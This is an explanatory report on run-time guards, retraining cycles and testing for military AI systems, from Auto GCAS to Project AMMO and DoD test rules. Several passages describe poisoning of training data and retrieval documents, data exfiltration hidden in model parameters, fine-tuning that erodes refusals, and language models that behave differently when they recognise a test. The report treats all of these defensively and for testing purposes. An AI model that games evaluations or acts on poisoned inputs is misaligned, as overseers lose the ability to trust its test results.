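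Published totals of aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS have risen over time. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots up to July 2020. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the maker, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These saves are strong evidence for a safety device, because each aircraft was about to crash. AFRL also says that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain, but this is a claim about capability rather than a count of actual saves. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported continuing work to expand and upgrade the system on the F-16.

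Pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not interfere during landing and refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. To find out when a recovery would feel like interference, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. As a result, the designers aimed to start each recovery less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

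### What the guard cannot guarantee

Like any automatic stop, a guard covers only dangers that its designers foresaw and its sensors can measure. Auto GCAS keeps a jet from hitting the ground but does not check whether the jet is attacking the right target. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such systems protect the vehicle rather than its mission. For example, a guard could steer a boat around ten obstacles but leave it without enough fuel to get home.

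The guard also needs the vehicle's position. According to Wetsig, Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain database, so jamming threatens one of its main inputs. Its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. That is sensible with a pilot on board, but on an unmanned aircraft it could remove the protection just when both the link and the navigation have failed. Such an aircraft needs a cruder rule for that case, such as climbing above all the terrain in the area.

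Having several sensors doesn't help if the same fault affects them all. In January 2025, water in the hydraulic fluid of an F-35 in Alaska froze and kept the landing gear from extending fully. All the valid sensors then indicated that the jet was on the ground, so its software switched to the control rules for taxiing and landing while it was in the air. According to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, the aircraft became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected with minor injuries, and the Air Force lost the $196.5 million jet. The normal flight controls made the switch, but a run-time guard using the same false readings could make the same mistake.

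Any proof of safety also depends on a mathematical model of the vehicle. A boat with a damaged engine or a strong current behind it may need 120 metres to stop instead of 90. Designers can add a buffer, but a large one makes the guard step in too often. A guard also adds parts that can fail and software that an enemy can attack, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would be enough.

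Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Some other systems wait for a human to assess the problem, but a vehicle without a link could run out of fuel while waiting.

### Accidents with the US Navy's uncrewed boats

During a US Navy test of its leading drone boats off California in July 2025, one built by Saronic stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a boat built by rival BlackSea Technologies hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. Video of the collision shows the BlackSea boat approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

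A few weeks earlier, during another test, a BlackSea craft suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment. DroneXL (2025), summarising the Reuters report, attributes the accidents to software errors and to failed communication between the boats' own controls and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This explanation comes from unnamed people familiar with the accidents, not from a published investigation.

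Neither account mentions jamming, but both accidents are relevant to what a boat should do when its link fails. Stopping is a poor fallback if other vessels don't detect the stopped boat in time. The moving boat needed a safeguard that could recognise an obstacle and brake or turn, regardless of the autonomy software's commands. The towed boat needed a simpler one, a physical cut-off that a person can operate without a link or working software to keep the engine from driving the boat during a tow. Other vessels will probably need such a cut-off too, since Just Security mentions a project called Whiplash to build autonomous armed jet skis.

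### The override link as a target

A link that lets an operator stop a drone also gives the enemy something to jam, trace or break into. Some designers therefore prefer a drone that needs no link after launch, but then nobody can call it back if the target turns out to be a school bus.

The effect of jamming depends on what a drone does when it receives no order. Suppose 20 armed drones approach their targets, and jamming cuts off 12 of them. If each needs a final order to attack, only the 8 still connected can attack. If each attacks unless it is ordered to stop, all 20 can attack, and the 12 without a link cannot be called off. A commander might reasonably accept that loss of control when the target is a radar on an empty hilltop, but drones sent against vehicles on a public road should need a final order.

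An enemy can also exploit the fallback. If every drone flies straight home when it loses the link, a cheap jammer can turn back a whole attack, and an observer can follow one of the drones to its crew. If a drone always lands instead, the enemy can capture it. Crews can vary the return route or have drones wait at a point far from the launch site, but this takes more planning and battery power.

Some protective systems need a data link, so removing the link altogether isn't always safer. The Air Force laboratory has built a successor to Auto GCAS that also prevents collisions between aircraft. Before the new system's F-35 flight tests, planned for 2022, Wetsig reported that it was ready except for a fast, encrypted data link to share the jets' positions.

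An armed drone can keep a receiver on without transmitting, so the enemy has no signal to trace, and accept only orders that reduce the danger: stop, return or disarm. An intruder who broke into such a link could take the drone out of action but could not give it a new target. If all the drones in a formation shared a key, the intruder could still stop them all with one message, so each drone needs its own key.

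## Retraining a model during operations

An override leaves the model unchanged, so a force has to retrain the model or find a quicker remedy to stop a recurring mistake. Retraining during operations is a cycle in which the force notices the drift, collects and labels examples, trains, tests and approves a new version, then distributes it and keeps the old one ready.

### The cycle, step by step

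Suppose a brigade's recognition model misses trucks painted in zebra stripes, like the Russian ones of June 2026. These misses are harder to notice than false detections of inflatable launchers, because analysts have no detection to reject. West, Keene and colleagues recount in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* how US Marines got past an AI surveillance system in an exercise by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. The system did not recognise them as people, so its list of detections would not have revealed the failure.

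The brigade can have an analyst check a random sample of frames without boxes for missed trucks. At ten seconds a frame, 300 frames take 50 minutes. If none shows a truck, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unboxed frames do. Software can also help. *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, describes a tool that detects drift in data such as images. Such tools typically turn each image into a list of numbers and raise an alert when recent lists differ from those of the training images. They would probably react to stripes, but also to fresh snow that doesn't make the model less accurate, and they could miss a decoy that looks just like a launcher.

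To collect examples, drone crews save footage of striped trucks from several angles and at different times of day and send it to the engineers. Radio links slow this down. An hour of video recorded at 5 megabits a second takes five hours to send over a link that carries 1 megabit a second, whereas 3,600 still images of 200 kilobytes each take about an hour and a half. West and colleagues, writing about the Australian forces, say that classification rules and unconnected computer systems also cause delays. In the United States, a 2026 strategy memo gave the Pentagon's digital and AI office authority to order the release of department data to cleared users, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). That may settle disputes over access, but it can't recover data that a sensor never recorded. *Demining Hormuz*, published by Hunterbrook,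 an outlet with links to investors, reports that the sonar recorded nothing on several American mine-hunting missions and that the crews found out only afterwards.

Labelling means drawing a box around each vehicle and naming it. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to 'Operate at the Wet Edge'*, Haase, a US Navy programme manager, explains that developers can start work only when they can access stored, labelled data. If each of the brigade's 3,600 images takes one minute, the job takes 60 hours, or two days for three people working ten hours a day. The best labellers are analysts who know the vehicles, and they are usually busy watching live video. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes software that groups similar images, which helps people find a new kind of target faster.

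The maker's engineers then train the model on the new images and a selection of old ones. This takes hours on suitable computers if the engineers have the model's parameters and the old training data. They often also have to compress the model to run on a small processor. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* promises "minimal accuracy loss" from one such tool, but the brigade should test the compressed version because that is the version the aircraft will use.

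People who did not train the model test it on footage that the engineers never used, including footage of old target types. The amount of testing needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Testers often lack separate examples because the engineers want all the footage of striped trucks for training.

An officer with the authority to accept the remaining risk then approves the new version. West and colleagues write that Australian units typically can't change software without several stages of certification, and that most updates must go through the manufacturer or the procurement system. They propose agreeing on boundaries beforehand, such as permitted types of model and limits on mission settings, so that authorised people in the field can approve updates that stay within them. A new model can stay within these boundaries and still be worse than the old one, so the officer also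 needs the test results.

Technicians distribute the approved model to the drones. A 40-megabyte file takes over five minutes to send at 1 megabit a second, so updating a hundred drones one after another takes about nine hours. Some drones will be in the air or out of range, so the brigade will fly two versions for a while. Without a list of which drone runs which version, an analyst can't tell whether a drone has detected no striped trucks because there are none or because it still has the old model.

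Each drone should also keep the old version and its settings on board so that a technician can switch back within minutes. The commander can decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback, for example two missed launchers in a day. Crews are tempted to leave the old version off because small drones have little storage and a backup seems useless until the new version fails.

Ukrainian units used a rough version of this cycle in 2022, according to West and colleagues. When new Russian camouflage and decoys confused their drones' recognition software, soldiers sent fresh images to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model and issued a patch within days. West and colleagues admire the speed but warn that such improvised updates lack quality control and can leave units with incompatible versions. They want a permanent support unit to do this work. Australia already has such a unit for electronic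 warfare. It regularly sends aircraft new data files on the threats they may meet.

### Where the time goes

The brigade can add up the steps:

cycle time = notice + collect + label + train + test + approve + distribute

All times in the table are in hours. In the "faster training" case, training takes 2 hours instead of 12. In the "faster people" case, there are six labellers instead of three, and approval is given in the field within boundaries that commanders agreed on earlier.

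| Step | Now | Faster training | Faster people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Collect | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Label | 48 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Train | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Test | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Approve | 72 | 72 | 4 | 4 |
| Distribute | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 192 | 182 | 100 | 90 |

Adding three labellers and speeding up approval shortens the retraining cycle from 192 hours to 100, whereas training the model six times as fast shortens it by only 5%. If the enemy repaints its trucks every seven days, a model from the 192-hour cycle always arrives after the pattern has changed again. With the 100-hour cycle, the model is up to date for 68 of the 168 hours between repaintings.

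West and colleagues want a force to be able to create, check and deploy an update within 24 to 72 hours. If the brigade sped up only labelling and approval, it would need 76 hours from the moment someone notices the drift, which is just over the limit. Faster training as well would reduce this to 66 hours. Computing power therefore starts to matter only after the brigade has dealt with labelling and approval.

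In July 2026, the US Navy adopted "mean time to effect", a measure of the whole cycle. According to The Decoder, timing starts when the Navy captures new data. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists five stages from collection to use, each dependent on the one before, which helps to locate a bottleneck. A programme could also improve its score by testing less, so the Navy would need to report accuracy alongside speed.

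### Quicker remedies

Even 90 hours is a long time to leave a dangerous fault in place, and some faults don't need retraining at all.

| Remedy | When it suits | Time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Wrong boxes have lower scores than right ones | Minutes | The model misses more real targets, or marks more false ones |
| Add a rule | Someone can describe the mistake exactly | Minutes to hours | The enemy works out the rule |
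| Roll back | The fault came with the last update | Minutes to hours | Faults that the update had fixed return |
| Withdraw from use | The fault could kill people and nobody understands it | Minutes, with a fallback ready | People have to do the work by hand |
| Retrain | The change will last and people can label it | Days or weeks | New faults appear |

On the morning with the inflatable launchers, the model marked 20 objects, 12 of them decoys. Suppose a higher threshold removes nine decoys and two real launchers. Six of the nine objects still marked are then real launchers, compared with eight of 20 before. The higher threshold is better when a wrong strike could kill a family, but worse when the two missed launchers are shelling a town. Against striped trucks, the brigade would instead lower the threshold and have analysts reject the extra false detections.

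A rule might make the software ignore launchers in a field where the brigade has already found decoys. The rule works until the enemy parks a real launcher there, so it should expire after a day or two. Units can make such changes only if the software's maker lets them. West and colleagues give the example of a jammer with fixed frequencies, which becomes useless against drones as soon as the enemy moves to another band.

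Retraining is also the wrong choice when an operation will end before the new model arrives, or when there are too few examples to train on. A model trained on 15 pictures of a new vehicle, all taken in one orchard, may learn to recognise the orchard instead of the vehicle.

### Instructions, documents or fine-tuning

The staff usually has three ways to correct a recurring mistake by a large language model. Suppose a headquarters uses one to summarise reports, and it writes map coordinates in the wrong format. One way is to add a sentence to the standing instructions, which will probably fix the problem within minutes and which anyone can remove later. However, the model may not always follow the instruction, and a long list of instructions can contain contradictions.

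If the model confuses two battalions after a reorganisation, the staff should update the reference documents. Before the model answers, software searches these documents and adds the relevant passages to the request. A clerk can replace the old organisation chart in an hour, and officers can check which document an answer came from. However, the software may retrieve the wrong passage, or an old chart that someone forgot to delete. An enemy who can add a document to the collection can also give the model false information.

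Fine-tuning suits a skill that is hard to put into words, such as interpreting the slang in intercepted radio messages. It requires many good examples and takes days or longer once people have prepared and checked them. It is a poor way to teach facts that change, because nobody can delete a single fact from the model's parameters the way they can delete a document. It can also weaken abilities unrelated to the examples, including the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A force that doesn't host the model can fine-tune it only if the supplier offers this.

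It therefore makes sense to try changing the model's instructions first, then the documents it is given, and to fine-tune only if both fail. Every change needs a test, even if it is only one sentence. The staff could keep 200 typical requests with checked answers and run them before and after each change.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy has tried to shorten the retraining cycle for underwater vehicles that hunt mines. Their sonar detects anything unusual on the seabed, and a recognition model identifies what might be a mine. Drift is a constant problem. According to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, recognition gets worse in coastal waters because of the abundant marine life.

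Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) began in 2022, when the Defense Innovation Unit hired five companies to build tools for monitoring, retraining and redeploying target recognition models for uncrewed underwater vehicles. Other organisations, such as Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, developed the models. At a naval exercise in the autumn of 2023, the teams collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. ExecutiveBiz reports that in June 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit said the time needed to update models on the vehicles had fallen by 97%. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* and Verdict (2024) both report a drop from six months to a few days.

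The main software supplier has published two sets of figures. Domino Data Lab (2024) announced that retraining had fallen from 12 months to two weeks, and deployment to the vehicles from six months to two weeks. Its *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* gives six days for each, which the company repeated in August 2026. Neither account explains the difference. For deployment, the six-day figure fits the government's percentage better, because a 97% cut from six months (about 182 days) leaves between five and six days, while a fall to two weeks would be a 92% cut. At six days each, the whole update would take 12 days if deployment follows retraining.

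These figures measure only time, not whether the retrained models found more mines or raised fewer false alarms. The accounts also don't break the days down by step, so they may leave out labelling or approval. Much of the reduction probably came from less waiting rather than faster computing. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that the Navy used to tie software updates to hardware maintenance, and that the project separated the two.

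In April 2026 the Navy gave Domino a new contract worth $16.6 million for the first year and up to $99.7 million if the Navy takes every option until April 2031, according to the Defense Department's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026). The notice covers machine learning for systems throughout the department and does not mention mines or the Strait of Hormuz. Stone (2026) connected the contract with the Iranian mines there in a Reuters report, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Stone that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in "a week rather than a year". The Navy did not immediately comment. A week seems possible if the Navy already has labelled sonar images of Iranian mines, but collecting them could take much longer.

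American teams then searched the strait for four months with divers, robotic boats and underwater craft. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that shipping executives were confident by September that the southern part was clear. There appears to be no public account of what retrained models contributed. Data are also missing on a related system, the mine-hunting equipment for the Navy's Littoral Combat Ships. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Navy did no operational testing of it on one class of these ships in fiscal 2025, and that the Pentagon's tester had too little data to judge whether it works. If the Navy doesn't know how well an old version performed, it can't show that a quick update has improved it.

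### Training on Ukraine's combat data

Ukraine has far more recent training examples than a peacetime force can collect, and it lets outsiders use them to train models. Its Brave1 Dataroom, which opened in January 2026, holds visual and thermal images of flying targets, especially Shahed attack drones, taken in different weather and by different sensors. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* lists the American company Palantir among the organisations that helped create it. A second platform, Avengers Labs, offers Ukrainian and foreign companies millions of labelled frames from combat flights.

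The age of training data matters as much as its quantity. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that Russian crews add cages and improvised armour to their tanks, so a model trained on older pictures may not recognise them. Companies also need pictures that suit their product. A maker of interceptor drones needs thousands of pictures of Shahed drones from every angle, but doesn't need pictures of trenches.

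Developers send their training and testing code to a secure platform, which runs it on the footage. They "cannot copy or extract the data itself", the ministry's inspector general Yurii Myronenko told UNITED24 Media. Outside firms audit the platform every year. Running the code on the platform protects the footage better than sending copies to developers would, but some information can still get out. A trained model may retain details of individual images, and malicious code could hide data in the model's parameters or in error messages. The platform's staff therefore have to inspect all submitted code and everything that leaves the platform.

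There is little public evidence on the results. The ministry says that real data "significantly improves" recognition but gives no accuracy figures. According to UNITED24 Media, the detection tool Vezha runs on about 50,000 video streams and helps to find thousands of potential targets a month. CEPA cites a ministry figure of more than 2,000 Russian targets a day, or over 60,000 a month, for Delta, the system that includes Vezha. The larger number probably counts everything that Delta supports, not only the recognition model's detections. Neither figure shows how many detections were correct or how much training on the platform improved a model.

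### How retraining can make a model worse

A model retrained only on striped trucks can become worse at recognising launchers even as its average score rises. Suppose the test set has 950 trucks and 50 launchers. The old model recognises 80% of the trucks and 90% of the launchers, a total of 805 vehicles. The new one recognises 90% of the trucks and 40% of the launchers, a total of 875. The overall score has risen from 80.5% to 87.5%, but the model now misses 30 launchers instead of five. The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the training data and set a minimum score for every type of target.

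The model's own mistakes can also become labels. To save time, labellers often start from the boxes the current model has drawn and correct them. If the model labels 100 decoys as launchers and tired labellers correct only 60, the other 40 train the next version to label decoys as launchers. Similarly, if the brigade saves only frames in which the model drew a box, labellers never see the trucks it missed in the other frames. The brigade can guard against both problems by having people label a random sample of all frames without seeing the model's output, then comparing those labels with the corrected ones.

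An enemy who knows that a force retrains on battlefield footage can plant data in front of its cameras. For example, the enemy could set out 200 decoys that look almost exactly like its 20 real launchers. The force identifies the decoys, labels them correctly and trains on them, and the new model then rejects real launchers as well. In a slower version, the enemy puts an unusual mark on harmless lorries for weeks, until the model associates the mark with civilian traffic, and then paints the same mark on its launchers. Someone with access to the stored data could also change the labels directly.

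No single check catches all of this. If engineers record where and when each image was collected, they can remove a suspect batch and retrain without it. They can also limit the share of images from any one place, say to 5%, or 180 of the 3,600 images. The most useful protection is probably a set of test images from trusted sources that never includes field data. If a new version rejects launchers in that set, the brigade keeps the old one. But the set has to grow as real vehicles change, and every addition needs the same scrutiny.

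### Who owns the recordings

If the supplier keeps the data, the brigade cannot run any of these checks, not even sampling 300 frames without boxes, and would have to ask the supplier how well its product works. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data it needs to monitor performance, since many of its AI systems are proprietary.

Suppliers have reasons to hold on to data. Labels and tools cost them money, and a company that combines recordings from several customers can often build a better model for all of them. Keeping contractors' data separate can also make sense. Domino says one advantage of Project AMMO was that three contractor teams could work in one system without exposing data to each other. But the Navy still needs someone on its own side who can see the failures of all three.

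A force can let the supplier keep its tools but still insist on getting its own recordings. The contract should give the force the raw sensor data, the labels, the boxes that analysts rejected and a log of which model version produced each output, all in a format other software can read. It should also let the force pass these to another company, even after the contract ends. West and colleagues go further and want defence ministries to control the development kits and update tools, so that a unit doesn't depend on the manufacturer for each change. Suppliers may charge more for such terms. The contract also needs a deadline in hours for handing over recordings, because a supplier allowed 30 days could stretch the brigade's eight-day cycle to more than five weeks.

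## Verifying a model before use and after every change

The brigade's retraining cycle gives testers 16 hours to find out whether the new version recognises striped trucks, whether it still recognises everything else, and whether analysts notice when it is wrong. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output, and some vision models have hundreds of millions of parameters, most of which have no straightforward meaning. Engineers also change these systems often, which makes it harder to generalise from any one test.

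### What the tests have to show

A model's accuracy is hard to judge without measuring how well people do the same job. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed a great deal since then, so those figures are out of date. The Defense Department doesn't appear to have published a newer comparison, although it relied on Maven to help choose thousands of targets in Iran.

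A comparison is fair if people and software get the same images and the time they would have in an operation. An analyst who scores 84% with a minute for each image may do much worse with five seconds. The test also needs enough images to tell close scores apart. With 200 images, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is too wide to show that the analysts are better than a model that scores 80%. With 2,000, the margin is less than two points.

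Testers also need to measure the person and the machine together, because how they divide the work can matter more than the accuracy of either. Suppose analysts find 84% of the launchers in a set of videos, the software finds 60%, and the two make unrelated mistakes. If the analysts look only at objects the software has marked, the team finds 84% of 60%, or about 50%, which is less than either finds alone. If the analysts search all the footage and the software adds what they missed, the team finds about 94%. Both will probably miss many of the same launchers under netting, so 94% is optimistic. A test of the software alone would give 60% in both cases.

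The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists measures for teams of people and these systems. They include response time, workload, and whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. According to the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. Until they are, exercises with planted errors are a reasonable start.

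To test a model against enemy deception, a force needs a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the model fail. To test a recognition model, the team might paint trucks, build decoys or feed false signals to a sensor. The Department of Defense manual also requires tests of data poisoning (tampering with a model's training or test data) and of attempts to extract information from the system. The red team should know how the model works, because the enemy may have captured a drone with a copy on board.

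The network that hosts the model needs its own tests. An intruder can defeat even a perfect classifier by replacing the model file, altering the video before it reaches the model, or deleting detection boxes from the analyst's screen. Testers should also confirm that the file on the drone is identical to the one they tested by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each, which takes seconds.

### Why a security approval is not enough

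Before software can run on an American military network, an official normally has to accept the security risk by granting an authority to operate. Reviewers check who can log in, whether administrators have patched known flaws, how the system protects stored data and what it logs. These checks don't measure the model's accuracy, so a model that labelled every truck a launcher could pass if the system running it was secure.

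Evidence that a model is accurate and evidence that it is secure go out of date for different reasons. If the enemy repaints its trucks, the model's accuracy can fall sharply while every security control still works. If someone discovers a flaw in the server's operating system, the model is as accurate as before, but its security approval needs to be reviewed. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rightly separates the two, calling for "security and functionality measures". A commander who hears that a system is "approved" should ask whether the approval covers accuracy, security or both.

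### How many clean trials a claim needs

Some failures should almost never happen, such as marking a bus full of people as a launcher. To show that a failure is rare, testers run many trials and hope to see none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, that chance is only 5%, so a clean result supports this claim:

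failure rate below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim a failure rate under 1%. They need 3,000 such trials to claim a rate under 0.1%. At ten seconds each, 3,000 simulated runs take 8.3 hours on one simulator or 50 minutes on ten. A unit that managed 20 real flights a day would need 150 days.

A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer:

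| Claim | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 trials | 475 trials | 630 trials |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 trials | 4,750 trials | 6,300 trials |
| Time for the 0.1% claim on one simulator | 8.3 hours | 13.2 hours | 17.5 hours |

Testers have to fix the number of trials and the permitted failures before they start. Otherwise they could repeat a test until the model passes. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A supplier that ran 14 batches of 300 trials on that model and reported only the best batch would have about an even chance of reporting no failures. A force that accepts a supplier's results should therefore ask for the results of every run.

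The trials also have to be independent. Ten drone flights can easily yield 3,000 video frames, but frames from one flight share the same weather, camera and vehicles. If a model completes all ten flights without a failure, that counts as ten trials and supports only the cautious claim that the model would fail on fewer than about 26% of flights. Simulators have the same problem. Three thousand clean runs show that the model rarely fails in the simulator, but if the simulator has no mud, they don't test how the model handles muddy lenses.

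Even a model with a strong test result can make many mistakes in a large operation. At 5,000 targets a day, the highest daily figure Project Maven has given, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean five failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those failures people would catch and how much harm the rest would do.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, but in war the enemy can change those conditions. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, and 30 of them include launchers under netting. The overall failure rate is below 0.1%, but the 30 netting trials show only that the rate for netted launchers is below about 10%. If the enemy then covers every launcher, the 10% limit applies. The trials set no limit on the failure rate for inflatable launchers with heaters inside, because none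 were included.

Random testing is also bad at finding the weaknesses that an enemy would look for. If a paint pattern defeats the model every time but occurs naturally in only one scene in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random trials will never include it. An enemy that discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck within a week.

For this reason, testers should not average a red team's results with those of the random trials. Recording how much effort each success took is more useful. If two people with cheap paint beat the model in an afternoon, the enemy will probably manage it too. If six specialists with a copy of the model fail to beat it in two weeks, the commander has some reason for confidence but cannot express it as a percentage. Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results may not carry over to real use.

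### A test procedure for hours, days or weeks

It is better for a force to agree beforehand on shorter versions of its full test programme, each with limits on how units may use the updated model. A force that insists on the full programme for every update will keep using models it knows are wrong, while skipping tests under pressure may send a worse model to a hundred drones.

The testers first make sure they can go back to the old version. They install the new model on one drone, switch back, and check that everything works. They do this on the ground because switching back sometimes fails, for instance when the update has changed the format of the drone's stored settings and the old software can't read them.

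The next step is regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. Testers run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare the results for each type of target, with a minimum score for each type. Software can do nearly all of this without supervision, but the tests cover only what somebody previously thought worth testing.

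The testers then run a fixed set of hard cases, perhaps 200 of them, drawn from past mistakes and errors that could kill people. The brigade's set would include ambulances, school buses, launchers under netting and the inflatable decoys. The average score matters less here. If the old version identified every ambulance correctly and the new one marks two as launchers, the testers should reject the new version, however well it does on trucks. They should also keep the images from the engineers, who would otherwise tend to use them to train the model.

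The next step is to try the new model alongside the old one. Both receive the same live video, but analysts on duty see only the old model's boxes, so the new model can't affect operations. If the two mark 5,000 objects in three hours and disagree on 2% of them, someone can examine all 100 disagreements in 50 minutes at half a minute each. This is an efficient way to find new mistakes, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make or show how analysts would react to the new boxes.

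Testers can check a new version of a cyber detector by logging which machines it would have isolated while the old version stays in control. This method is much weaker for software that steers a boat. The boat follows the old controller, so the test can't show how the new one responds to the results of its own steering. Testers need to run the new controller in a simulator for that, and then on a boat in empty water with a simple backup controller on board.

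After this, a few units use the new version while the others keep the old one. The brigade might start with five drones out of 100 and have an analyst check every box the new version draws, plus a sample of frames without boxes. It also sets conditions for a rollback, such as one ambulance marked as a launcher. The person on duty needs the authority to order the rollback without a meeting.

| Time | Tests | First use | What stays unknown |
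|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Rollback check, regression tests, hard cases, three hours beside the old version | Five drones, with an analyst checking every box | Performance at other times of day and in other weather, rare failures, how crews will react |
| 4 days | The six-hour tests, new footage, a day of red-team attacks, a trial beside the old version by day and night, a short exercise with analysts | 25 drones, then all if there is no serious failure | Other seasons and regions, tired crews, tricks the red team didn't think of |
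| 6 weeks | The four-day tests, flights over real vehicles and decoys, full crews at operational tempo, attacks on the network | All drones, in stages | Whatever the enemy invents next, and whether conditions have changed since the tests began |

The six-hour version of the tests fits into the brigade's 16 hours. Checking the rollback takes half an hour, 3,000 regression runs on ten simulators take 50 minutes, the hard cases take an hour, and running the new model alongside the old one takes three hours, which leaves 40 minutes for a decision. This is acceptable for a model whose boxes an analyst checks one by one, because the analyst could still catch a new mistake. The airfield's air-defence battery needs the longer tests because it launches unless someone stops it. Until those are complete, the crew can keep the old version in control and run the new one on the live radar picture without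 the ability to launch.

Even the six-week version can leave a model out of date. If the enemy repaints its trucks every seven days, a model that passes after 42 days has been tested on old paint. For recognizing trucks, where a miss is usually recoverable, a force may do better with several quick releases under close supervision than with one thorough release that is out of date. This reasoning does not extend to the decision to attack.

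### The American testing rules

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department acquires them. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and repeatedly test the weapon's resistance to cyber attack. When they retest a weapon after a change, they should use automated tools where feasible and identify any new "operating states", such as a search mode the weapon did not have before. The department's operational test office can order additional tests for each new state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational testing of the whole system.

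A less well-known clause requires tests to confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. A test team could check this by introducing a new decoy without warning and timing how long the engineers take to deliver a corrected version that passes the regression tests. A model that took six months to correct would fail, even if it performed well.

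The manual gives testers a more detailed procedure. It separates the data that developers use from an independent test set, which they never see and which shares no examples with their data. The test set must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and it should grow over time. The manual also warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, so a retrained model must be tested even if its training data hasn't changed. It requires testers to consider the effects of compressing a model for a smaller processor, detect drift in time, and support a return to earlier versions if problems appear. To make this possible, test organisations should help write contracts that give them access to the developer's training data, the model's parameters and the training methods.

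Each document has a gap:

| Document | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Binding, with an update overdue | Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, and software that is not part of a weapon system |
| Manual 5000.101, December 2024 | Binding when issued | Reinforcement learning and generative AI |
| AI-enabled systems guidebook, February 2025 | Advice | Generative AI, which later editions are to cover |
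| Autonomous systems guidebook, September 2025 | Advice | Decision aids that do not act physically |

The manual offers no procedure for generative AI or reinforcement learning, two of the fastest-growing kinds of military AI, so it suits image recognition best. Generative AI includes the large language models that staffs use. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to make a series of choices, is a common way to train vehicle controllers. Other offices in the department may have their own guidance.

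It is unclear whether the manual still applies in full. It tells testers to evaluate five ethical principles, including that AI should be equitable, meaning fair and unbiased. Hegseth has since declared that "gone are the days of equitable AI" and redefined responsible AI as truthful, secure and lawful, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Testers should still measure some kinds of bias, whatever terms the department uses. If a model mistakes farm vehicles for military ones twice as often in one region as in another, people in the first region face a greater risk of a wrong strike, and the average score will not show the difference.

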